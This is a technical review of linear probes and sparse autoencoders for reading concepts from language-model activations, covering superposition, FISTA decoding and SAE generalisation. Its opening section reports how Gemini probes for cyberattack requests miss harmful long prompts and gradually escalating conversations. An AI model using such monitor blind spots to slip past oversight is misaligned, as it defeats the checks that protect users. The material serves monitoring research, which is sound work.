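*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, tests these designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. The fitting set had 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that gradually became harmful. The long test prompts surrounded a request with entire code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The multi-turn tests used conversations that became harmful over several turns or discussed security without becoming harmful.

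| Design | Harmful long prompts missed | False alarms, long prompts | Harmful conversations missed | False alarms, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention in training, highest token in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 70.5% |
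| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Attention, with long prompts in the fitting set | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

On long prompts, the errors match the arithmetic above. Averaging and attention missed nearly all positives, and taking the highest token score caused many false alarms. The moving average also caused too many false alarms, because it halves a token's weight at each step back and so smooths only about as much as averaging three tokens. The ten-token windows kept both kinds of error low without any long prompts in the training data. Adding long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute to train.

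The exact percentages also depend on the threshold. The researchers set it using only short prompts, and they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. A different threshold would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

No probe handled the conversations well. The probes with few false alarms still missed at least a quarter of the harmful conversations. A likely reason is that 41 examples are too few for a probe to learn to detect gradual escalation, and a better way of combining tokens can't make up for the lack of examples. Small differences in the last column mean little, because the percentages are consistent with a test set of only about 61 harmless conversations.

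Comparing probe designs on test prompts that resembled the fitting set would have favoured the wrong design. On nine public data sets of this kind, the plain attention probe was at or near the top, with a median AUROC of 0.98, but the same design missed 88% of the harmful long prompts.

### When the way of combining tokens matters less

The way of combining tokens matters less when texts are of similar length. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 methods across 17 concepts and three models, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. The best, a window-based method, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token alone. The gap was larger, 0.04 to 0.11, for concepts of medium difficulty. The ranking of methods hardly changed between layers, so a developer can probably choose the layer and the method separately. But tests on passages of similar length can't reveal the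 dilution that made the Gemini probes fail on long prompts.

The best probe design depends on where in the text the evidence appears. Signs of high stakes can occur anywhere in a conversation, and on the real conversations the probes that read every token scored 0.74 to 0.77, while the last-token probes scored 0.69. The sycophantic replies followed a template and differed from honest ones mainly in the final word, so a last-token probe did best. The averaging probes did worst because most of the words they averaged were the same in both kinds of reply. A last-token probe might do poorly on sycophantic replies that end with a polite closing sentence.

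Taking the maximum across tokens works better when the probe first learns which patterns to look for in each token. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which studies the detection of false answers, the maximum did worse than the average in nine of twelve tests on raw activations. When a small network processed each token first, the maximum did better in all twelve. With raw activations, each entry of the combined vector can come from a different token, so the vector may not correspond to any token in the text.

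### A linear probe or a small network

A small network can separate classes that a linear probe's flat boundary cannot, but it can also fit more chance patterns in the fitting set. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe with a network that has one hidden layer of 256 units. Both use a model's activations from just before it starts to answer to predict whether it will solve a problem. The table shows the linear probe's results first, then the network's, for GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with three levels of reasoning effort.

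| Prediction | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of five answers is right, maths (AUROC) | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.64 / 0.76 |
| At least one of five answers is right, code (AUROC) | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.69 / 0.64 |
| Share of answers that are right, competition maths (rank correlation) | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.50 / 0.44 | 0.40 / 0.11 |

For maths at high effort, the network recovered most of what the linear probe had lost. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning leaves the information in the activations but makes it harder to read with a linear probe. However, the linear probe did better than the network on maths at medium effort, and at every effort level in the other two rows.

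The 0.12 advantage at high effort is also uncertain, because it is an average over three test sets, one of which has only 30 problems. The model got 28 of those right, so the AUROC on that set depends on how the probe ranks the two failures. A difference of 0.36 on that set alone would produce the whole advantage. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test transfer between subjects such as maths and code, so their results don't show which type of probe works better on a new kind of prompt.

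Other comparisons don't consistently favour networks either. In Agarwal's tests, a small network did worse than a linear probe on causation, contrast and hedging, apparently because it overfitted. The Gemini paper's best designs include a small network, but its linear baseline may be unfairly weak. On the public data sets, that baseline had a median AUROC of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression reached 0.95. The paper attributes the difference to training settings tuned for larger probes. A well-tuned averaging probe would still fail on long prompts because of dilution, but it might come closer to the best designs on short ones.

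A well-tuned linear probe is therefore the sensible starting point, and a network is worth using instead only if it is more accurate on kinds of prompt that neither was fitted to. If neither is accurate enough, the developer can pass the prompts that the probe is uncertain about to a language model. The Gemini team found that sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide.

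## Reading new combinations of concepts with a sparse dictionary

A linear probe can fail on a new combination of concepts even if its labels, data and design are good. When a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, an activation may contain enough information to identify every active concept even though no weighted sum of its values can extract that information. A sparse dictionary can in principle recover the concepts because any one text involves only a few of them.

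### Three concepts in two dimensions

A model stores concepts *linearly* if each activation is a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

A concept is *linearly readable* if a probe can recover its strength as a weighted sum w·h. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) points out that researchers have often treated these two properties as equivalent. Overlap between concepts' directions isn't enough to make the properties differ. If a plane contains only two concepts, a probe for the first can point at right angles to the second, so the second has no effect on it. With a third concept in the plane, the probe generally can't be at right angles to both of the others.

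Take the French, cookery and anger example again, where the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

This time, the strength of each of the two active concepts is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the probe should detect whether French is above 0.5. As before, only the new messages combine French with anger. The two numbers in an activation are

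y₁ = z₁ − z₂/2 − z₃/2

y₂ = (√3/2)(z₂ − z₃)

Adding y₂/√3 to y₁ cancels cookery:

y₁ + y₂/√3 = z₁ − z₃

For French with cookery, z₃ is 0, so y₁ + y₂/√3 equals the strength of French. For cookery with anger, it equals −z₃, which is never above 0.5. The rule "y₁ + y₂/√3 is above 0.5" therefore makes no errors on the fitting set, and no other straight boundary achieves this. But on the new messages, the expression equals the strength of French minus the strength of anger. A message with French at 0.9 and anger at 0.6 scores 0.3, so the probe misses it. Accuracy falls to 62.5%. The probe detects only a quarter of the messages in which French is above 0.5, and these misses are its only errors.

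Adding the missing pair to the fitting set wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the perfect rule for French with anger, "y₁ − y₂/√3 is above 0.5", is a different line. A compromise such as "y₁ is above 0.25" is right 87.5% of the time on both pairs that include French. Storing French more strongly also helps. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a formula for a version in which the first direction is twice as long, and it gives 75% at these angles.

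The activation nevertheless determines all three strengths. The three directions add up to zero, so raising every strength by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. The strengths (0.9, 0, 0.6), (1.0, 0.1, 0.7) and (0.3, −0.6, 0) all produce the same activation, but only the first set has no negative entries and at most two active concepts. Subtracting the smallest entry in any of these sets from all its entries gives the first set. This method recovers both strengths exactly for every pair, including the unseen one. It isn't linear, because the position of the smallest entry varies from message to message.

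### How many dimensions the two kinds of reading need

*Compressed sensing* is the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a few weighted sums. It gives a condition for when the method in the example works in general. Suppose there are m concepts, at most k are active at once, and their directions are random enough that no small group of them nearly cancels out. Recovery is then possible once the number of dimensions d exceeds roughly

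C k ln(m/k)

where C is a constant. The standard method considers every set of strengths that reproduces the activation and chooses the one with the smallest total, ignoring signs. (Two dimensions are too few for this guarantee, which is why the example also had to rule out negative strengths.)

Reading every concept with a linear probe takes many more dimensions. Garg and colleagues prove that the number must grow at least as fast as

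(k²/ln k) ln(m/k)

if the probes have to work for every combination of k concepts. In the worst case, all the active concepts push a probe's score the same way, so each may contribute only about 1/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so keeping the overlaps below 1/k takes about k² dimensions. Adding an offset and a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, doesn't change how the requirement grows.

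Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that for a million concepts with 100 active, nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions would be enough for nonlinear recovery but not for linear recovery. Both figures are rough because the researchers set the unknown constants to 1. In simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2, which would raise that estimate to about 1,840 dimensions.

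Many linear probes work well despite these figures, and Vompa (2026) explains part of the reason in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. The quadratic requirement applies to the worst combination of concepts, but much of the interference cancels in a typical combination. If the directions are random, a number of dimensions proportional to k ln m is enough to read a given combination linearly with high probability.

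Suppose 100 of a million concepts are active at strength 1 in 4,096 dimensions. The interference in any one probe's score has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or 0.16. With a threshold of 0.5, a probe for one inactive concept gives a false alarm about 0.07% of the time. But running probes for all million concepts on one prompt gives about 690 false alarms along with the 100 correct detections. A linear probe can therefore work as a monitor for one concept even when linear probes can't produce an accurate list of all the active concepts.

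The directions in a real model are not random, so a new combination may be harder to read than a typical one. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which can have similar directions because they usually occur together. The overlap helps when both are present, but it may interfere with reading "Christmas in July".

It is also unclear how densely language models pack their concepts. Elhage and colleagues note that compressed-sensing algorithms are much more powerful than a single network layer. If a model's own layers read concepts roughly linearly, the model would gain little from packing them too densely for a linear readout to recover. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can perform iterative sparse decoding, but calls the connection to what language models actually do speculative. The assumption that concepts combine additively is also only approximately true. *Behavioral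 Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) finds that the effects of individual SAE directions on a model's behaviour mostly add up, but leave some remainder in all 57 settings it tests.

### Solving for the code or predicting it

When the dictionary D is known, the usual way to find the code z for an activation h is to minimise

½‖h − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises active directions. The number λ sets the balance between them. FISTA, a standard algorithm for this problem, works as follows:

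1. Set every strength in z to zero.
2. Continue a little in the direction of the last change: q = z + β(z − previous z). The factor β is 0 in the first round and rises towards 1.
3. Compute what is still missing from the reconstruction, h − Dq.
4. Add ηDᵀ(h − Dq) to q. This raises the strengths of directions that point towards the missing part. The step size η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD.
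5. Move every strength towards zero by ηλ, and set it to zero if it would cross. If strengths can't be negative, set any negative ones to zero as well. The result is the new z.
6. Go back to step 2. FISTA typically takes 100 to 300 rounds.

If step 2 is left out, λ is negligible and η = 2/3, the estimate for the message with French at 0.9 and anger at 0.6 is (0.40, 0, 0.10) after the first round, (0.57, 0, 0.27) after the second and (0.89, 0, 0.59) after the tenth. Each later round removes a third of the remaining error. The method never uses the fitting set, so it works equally well whether or not a pair of concepts appeared together there.

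An SAE avoids these rounds by predicting the code with its encoder, a parametric map like the networks that place points on a plot. Training makes the encoder accurate for combinations like those in the fitting set but doesn't guarantee accuracy for others. The encoder also has the same form as the first round of FISTA, a matrix multiplication followed by a threshold. That round put French at only 0.40 because it had not yet corrected for anger.

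Training finds better weights than those used in FISTA's first round, but no weights give the right output for every pair. Suppose the encoder's output for French is ReLU(w·h + b) and always equals the strength of French. Messages with French alone require b = 0 and w·a₁ = 1. Adding cookery must not change the output, so w·a₂ = 0, and w·a₃ = 0 for the same reason. These three products add up to 1, but they must add up to 0 because a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0.

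O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder with one linear layer and a ReLU can't recover every sparse code exactly when there are more concepts than dimensions, even where compressed sensing can. They call the resulting loss the *amortisation gap*. They note that such an encoder may still be right with high probability on codes from a particular distribution, and that the proof doesn't cover encoders with several layers.

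They also measured the gap on artificial activations with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. Their recovery score matches each entry of the code to a concept and averages the correlations between recovered and true strengths, so 1 is perfect. With the true dictionary, an encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the one-layer encoder. Solving for each code, starting from the SAE's prediction, scored highest.

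The result changed when the methods also had to learn the dictionary. Solving for each code with the SAE's learned dictionary scored about the same as using the SAE's own encoder. Sparse coding, which also solves for the codes while learning the dictionary, scored over 10% higher. Solving for the codes therefore helped only when the dictionary was good enough.

On familiar data, a trained encoder and a method that solves for the strengths can give similar results. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the two chose about 82% of the same directions on a held-out batch, and the relative error was 0.024 lower with solving than with the encoder.

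### Withheld combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested new combinations directly, on artificial data with known true directions and strengths. They varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, usually with 10 active at a time. They chose the number of dimensions to satisfy the compressed-sensing condition, which gave 47 dimensions for 100 concepts. The task was again to detect whether concept 1 was above 0.5.

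Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in the fitting set, and only with concepts from the second half in the test set. The second-half concepts also occurred in the fitting set, but never with concept 1. A classifier could therefore do well during fitting by using the first-half concepts as evidence for concept 1.

They compared a linear probe on the raw activations with classifiers fitted to three kinds of code: those from several types of SAE, those FISTA finds with the true dictionary, and those FISTA finds with a dictionary learned from the data. They learned that dictionary by alternating between solving for the codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary's directions to reduce the reconstruction error.

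With the true dictionary, accuracy on the withheld combinations was about 0.97 at every size, so the activations contained enough information to read them. With up to 500 concepts, the learned dictionary reached 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. This gap depends on the setting, and in a separate test with 100 concepts the accuracies were 0.88 and 0.68. The SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

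With 100 concepts, increasing the fitting set from 100 to 1,000 activations raised the learned dictionary's recovery score from about 0.5 to 0.98. Two types of SAE levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 activations, and a third got worse with more data.

Neither way of learning a dictionary worked at large sizes. With 5,000 concepts, the learned directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, where 1 means the same direction. With 10,000 concepts, the recovery score of the FISTA-trained dictionary fell to about 0.3, and the dictionary did worse than the linear probe at detecting concept 1. The probe could still monitor that one concept fairly accurately because it was trained on labels for it, but linear readings fitted for all 10,000 concepts had a recovery score below 0.1.

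The two kinds of dictionary failed in different ways. The FISTA-trained dictionary did about equally badly on familiar and withheld combinations, so a test on familiar data would have revealed the problem. The SAEs did noticeably worse on withheld combinations, so their results on familiar data were misleadingly good.

### Whether the dictionary or the encoder is at fault

An SAE can fail because its directions are wrong or because its encoder chooses the wrong ones. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The recovery score stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, about the same as with the original encoder. If the encoder were the only problem, the score would have risen close to that of the true dictionary. A dictionary trained with FISTA scored 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the encoder's prediction made no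 difference, and changing λ helped modestly.

The exception was the TopK SAE, whose encoder keeps only the k largest entries. With 100 concepts, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its recovery score on withheld combinations was 0.87. Further dictionary learning with FISTA, starting from these directions, raised the score to 0.94 within 5 rounds, while a random start needed about 50. This advantage disappeared with 5,000 concepts. The encoder still activated about the right number of directions, but only 3% of them matched concepts that were present.

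Other work supports the view that SAE dictionaries can be badly wrong. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance in artificial data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The guarantees of compressed sensing don't rule out this failure, because they assume that the directions are known. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) calls that assumption unrealistic for neural networks.

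Barin-Pacela and colleagues' explanations are not entirely consistent. They introduce the SAE failures as a predictable result of a brittle encoder, and they call the encoder the bottleneck again when they vary the number of dimensions. Based on the swap experiment, however, they blame the dictionary. Elsewhere they report that replacing the encoder consistently improved the results, especially on withheld combinations, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that swapping it doesn't help.

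Most plausibly, both the dictionary and the encoder fail, and the dictionary limits what any encoder can recover. If its directions are badly wrong, even perfect decoding can't recover the concepts, so replacing the encoder gains little. The encoder would become the main obstacle if the directions were correct, as O'Neill and colleagues' tests with a known dictionary suggest. A bigger encoder may not remove that obstacle. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to an SAE's encoder in a three-concept example, the SAE recovered the familiar pairs almost perfectly but decoded every activation from the new pair as a familiar one.

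The swap experiment also can't show why the dictionary is wrong. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, point out that the encoder and the dictionary affect each other during training. Training adjusts each direction according to the codes, so if the encoder wrongly attributes part of an activation to cookery, the cookery direction moves to fit the error. A poor encoder could therefore cause a poor dictionary, and replacing the encoder after training would not fix the dictionary.

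The paper's method, BeFOND, has no encoder and solves for each code during training as well. On artificial data it recovered dictionaries better than SAEs did, and its advantage grew as the directions overlapped more. This supports the paper's explanation, but BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns rare concepts, which could account for some of the improvement. A researcher who already has an SAE can easily try swapping in FISTA, but this probably won't solve the problem. Using accurate codes while learning the dictionary looks more promising.

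### Tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare the codes only by how useful they were for classification. They used eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a person's occupation from a biography or the topic of a news article. For each task, they fitted one linear classifier to the raw activations and another to each kind of code. The table shows the average percentage of held-out texts that each classifier labeled correctly.

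| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE codes | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| FISTA codes with a learned dictionary | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the FISTA codes did better than the SAE codes on all eight tasks and better than raw activations on six. The advantage over raw activations was only 0.17 percentage points on both models (fewer than two texts in a thousand), too small to justify the extra computation in most applications. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, whereas O'Neill and colleagues used 406 million for GPT-2, so a fully trained SAE might compare differently.

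The experiment shows that solving for each code is feasible with a dictionary of 16,384 directions. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) applies a different method, also without a trained encoder, to models with up to 405 billion parameters. On Gemma-2, though, replacing activations with ITDA reconstructions harmed the model's predictions substantially more than using SAE reconstructions did.

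More rounds of solving don't always improve the reconstruction either. Vompa trained an SAE for Qwen3-4B whose encoder refines its first estimate. Putting one-pass reconstructions into the model raised its prediction loss by 0.10, while reconstructions refined for 16 rounds raised it by 0.13. Matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next, raised it by only 0.04. Vompa attributes this to a few very strong directions in language-model activations, which matching pursuit removes first. On an image model, where the directions were more even in strength, both methods improved on a single pass by similar amounts.

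None of these language-model tests withheld combinations of concepts. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues wrote their 2026 paper, no public benchmark did so for natural text, and they left building one to future work. Their classification results therefore show only how the methods compare on familiar kinds of text. The evidence that FISTA does better on new combinations comes only from artificial data, where the activations really are sums of a few concept directions.

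Such tests exist for images, where researchers can control every property. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) fitted linear probes to 10% of the possible combinations of properties and tested them on unseen combinations. The probes were more accurate when a model's activations were closer to a sum of separate parts, one for each property. But the images in one collection varied in only six properties, such as shape, size and colour. Representing so few properties requires little superposition, so success there doesn't show that a linear probe would work on an angry message in French.

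## Judging dictionary features on shifted data from real models

Suppose one entry of an SAE's code is active on nearly every toxic message from an English forum and on almost nothing else. Such an entry and the dictionary direction it multiplies form a *feature*. A researcher who wants to flag toxic customer emails in French can either use the same feature or fit a probe to the raw activations on the labelled forum messages.

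SAE training uses no labels, so the feature itself can't have adapted to accidents of the forum's labels. But a probe can use everything in the activation, including what the SAE discards. Like Barin-Pacela and colleagues in their language-model tests, the researcher can compare the two methods only by how well they predict labels, in this case on new data.

### A "living room" feature that ignores French

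Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on Gemma-2-9B. They fitted logistic regression to the raw activations at the last token of each prompt. For the SAE probe, they picked the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes, then fitted logistic regression to those. The SAE had about 131,000 features, with about 114 active at a time.

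The researchers used eight datasets and tested each probe on 300 shifted prompts. For three tasks, such as detecting the phrase "living room", they changed the language. For three tasks about historical figures, they altered the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. On the whole, logistic regression on the raw activations generalised better than probes on dictionary features.

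Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The SAE probes might use features linked to the label only by accident, or they might use relevant features that stop working on the new prompts. They tested the first explanation on three tasks where the SAE probes did badly. One language model described the eight main features for each task, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised AUROC on the shifted prompts by 0.024 for one task and 0.052 for another. The paper also reports a rise of 0.077 for the third task, but it describes pruning as a failure there, so the sign is probably a mistake. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift, so accidental links were not the main problem.

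The "living room" task supports the second explanation. The table shows the AUROC of five of its eight features on English prompts and on the French test prompts.

| What the feature seems to detect | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms and parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Indoor places and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Places within a house | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Computing and engineering terms | 0.92 | 0.45 |
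| Laboratory objects and materials | 0.73 | 0.65 |

The first feature has exactly the right description and is almost perfect in English, but it doesn't activate at all on the French translation of "living room". On the French prompts, it does no better than the feature for laboratory objects. A sensible description and a high score on familiar data are weak evidence that a feature will transfer.

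The dictionary may well contain another feature for the French phrase, but English prompts can't reveal it. A probe on the raw activations can use whatever the English and French activations have in common, while a feature that the encoder has set to zero carries none of that information. This is probably part of the probe's advantage.

Features did better than probes in one case. A majority vote of three language models marked about 25% of the labels in a standard grammar dataset as wrong. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the majority vote much more often than logistic regression did. A single feature has little room to fit mistakes in the labels, which a probe can learn. But when Kantamneni and colleagues flipped labels at random in all 113 of their datasets, SAE probes had no advantage on average. The grammar result is a good reason to inspect examples where a feature and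 the labels disagree, but not to expect features to handle bad labels better in general.

### When a better feature exists

A feature can fail on new data even if the same dictionary contains one that works. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, studied whether features of Gemma 2 detect that a question is answerable. They selected features using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions that the passage either answers or doesn't. They then tested these features on four other kinds of question:

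- similar questions about short passages;
- yes-or-no questions about passages;
- equations, some of which contain a variable with no given value;
- questions about the age of an actor, who is either famous or invented.

At layer 31, the best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the raw activations. Results for both varied widely on the other datasets. Several features and the probe did well on equations. A few features matched the probe on the similar questions, but the features did badly on the yes-or-no questions. Some features did well on the actor dataset, where the probe did badly. Combining features improved accuracy only on SQuAD.

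At layer 20, the features selected on SQuAD generally did worse. But when Heindrich and colleagues searched the dictionary again, they found features that selection on SQuAD had missed and that worked well for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the actors. The first test therefore didn't show that the dictionary lacked useful features for these datasets. There may still be no single feature that works on all of them, because the dictionary may divide answerability into separate features for passages, equations and people.

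This distinction matters less in practice, because a researcher who has labelled examples of the new kind can use them either to find the right feature or to fit a probe. The dictionary helps only if finding the feature takes fewer labels than fitting the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on familiar data with between 2 and 1,024 labelled examples, and found that adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods gave no average improvement at any size.

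Searching a large dictionary also makes lucky results likely. If 131,000 features classified 200 examples at random, with 100 from each class, the best would be right about 66% of the time. With 2,000 examples, this falls to about 55%. The examples used to choose a feature therefore can't be used to measure its accuracy. When labels from the new data are unavailable, it is more sensible to choose a feature that does well on several different old datasets than the one that does best on a single dataset.

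### Features on shifted images

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion. They trained SAEs on the final outputs, or embeddings, of three image models, using photographs from ImageNet. They fitted one linear classifier to the original embeddings and another to the complete SAE codes, and tested both on other collections with the same kinds of object. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the original embedding and then for the SAE code.

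| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 83.2 / 83.8 | 79.7 / 81.9 | 80.1 / 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 / 75.5 | 70.2 / 72.5 | 68.6 / 66.4 |
| Sketches | 62.2 / 63.4 | 53.5 / 53.8 | 28.8 / 25.4 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 58.2 / 61.8 | 42.1 / 39.6 | 5.0 / 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 75.2 / 66.3 | 57.5 / 55.8 | 27.3 / 23.2 |
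| Average of the four shifted sets | 67.6 / 66.7 | 55.8 / 55.4 | 32.4 / 29.4 |

SAE features did better than the original embeddings in only five of the twelve shifted comparisons, and their average was lower for all three models, although Olson and colleagues write that the features improve generalisation. For DINOv2, a loss of almost 9 points on artworks outweighed gains on three other sets. Olson and colleagues also acknowledge that tuning, which they lacked the resources to do, might have improved the classifiers on the original embeddings.

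Still, the 3.6-point gain on difficult photographs is too large to dismiss, and it comes from the strongest of the three models. Olson and colleagues suggest that ResNet did worse because it was trained only on ImageNet, so its embeddings are less general. This is plausible, but three models are too few to confirm it.

### Hiding words during SAE training

An SAE is trained to represent each input with few active features, which may explain some of its failures on new data. If a specific concept always occurs with a general one, the SAE can use one fewer active feature by letting the specific feature represent both. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "snake" because the feature for "snake" already covers the first letter. This is called *feature absorption*, and it leaves the general feature inactive on some inputs that fit its description.

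Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to prevent such shortcuts by breaking up groups of words that usually occur together. When collecting activations to train the SAE, they gave each token a 30% chance of being replaced with "...". They didn't change the SAE's training objective.

They tested masking on Kantamneni and colleagues' eight shifted datasets, using SAEs with about 20 active features. Masking raised the average AUROC by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but probes on the raw activations were still better for both models. Reconstruction became slightly worse. For Pythia, the share of variance explained fell from 72.2% to 71.3%, and masking half the tokens lowered it to 69.5%. With 160 active features, masking slightly improved reconstruction.

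Masking is therefore worth trying when someone is training an SAE anyway. The gain also suggests that more varied training activations make features more robust, although it doesn't show that reduced absorption is the cause.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Heindrich and colleagues mostly tested single features, Kantamneni and colleagues tested small selections, and Olson and colleagues gave their classifier all the features. A classifier with all the features can succeed even when one of them fails, so its success is weak evidence that any given feature keeps its meaning.

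How well SAE probes compare also depends on the strength of the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues re-examined a study by Bricken and colleagues in which SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. That study took each feature's highest value across all tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on familiar data, SAE probes won on 19.6% of datasets against a probe that read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when the baselines included an attention probe that could also read every token.

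The results also depend on the model and the shift, as the differences between DINOv2 and ResNet show. But the papers' results disagree less than their conclusions suggest. On average, raw activations did better on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets, before and after masking, and on Olson and colleagues' images. Only the answerability results are mixed. For the researcher with the French emails, a probe on the raw activations is the better default. The researcher can still use the toxicity feature to form hypotheses about what the probe might be relying on, and can replace the probe with it if the feature does better on labelled French examples.

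### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs and covering a whole concept

Different kinds of failure can produce the same accuracy figure. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of inputs and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it. The two sets may match on the available data but differ on other inputs. The paper therefore measures separately whether features stay inactive on unfamiliar inputs, whether they remain accurate on familiar concepts, and whether they cover a concept absent from SAE training.

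For the first two, Zhang and colleagues used ten classes of ImageNet photographs and added artificial points outside all of them. They selected combinations of features that were all active on a class but not on the artificial points. Only 2.2% of these points activated the selected combinations. But giving more weight to rejecting them in the selection raised the error on real photographs from 4.1% to 6.6% for one type of SAE and from 1.9% to 4.9% for another. The artificial points lay in random directions, so they were probably easier to reject than photographs of a similar but unfamiliar object would be.

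For the third, they left photographs of tench, a kind of fish, out of SAE training, then used labelled photographs to look for features that could still detect tench. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged photographs that really show tench) and recall (the share of tench photographs that are flagged). A single feature of a TopK SAE had an F1 of 0.98 when the training data included tench, while the best combination of features reached 0.80 when it didn't. For a ReLU SAE, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74.

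Without tench in training, the ReLU SAE's features still had a precision of 0.94, but their recall was only 0.61, so they missed 39% of the tench photographs. A researcher who checked only the flagged photographs would have thought the features worked very well. Tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from the others with a linear boundary, so features may cover less of other missing concepts.

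Features can also activate on inputs outside the concept they appear to represent. Zhang and colleagues looked for features representing a word's first letter in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. The feature they selected for a letter roughly matched it in only 5% of cases. One feature for "b" also activated on "getBean" and "listBox". The description "starts with b" had an F1 of 0.93 on a small sample of held-out tokens, but 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary. The sample contained fixed numbers of tokens from each group instead of their real proportions, which inflated the first score.

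### Why low reconstruction error isn't enough

A large reconstruction error can be a sign that inputs are unfamiliar, but the features may have changed meaning even when the error is small.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, explain why with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity requirement. Its dictionary W consists of k perpendicular directions of length 1, its code is z = Wᵀh, and its reconstruction is WWᵀh. Now rotate the directions among themselves with a matrix Q, where QQᵀ is the identity:

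W′ = WQ

W′W′ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

z′ = Qᵀz

Both dictionaries give exactly the same reconstruction for every possible activation, familiar or not, but their codes differ.

Suppose the first entry of z is 1 for toxic messages and 0 for harmless ones, and the second is 1 for messages in capitals and 0 for the rest. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives these codes:

| Message | Original code | Rotated code |
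|---|---|---|
| Harmless, lower case | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Toxic, lower case | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Harmless, capitals | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Toxic, capitals | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

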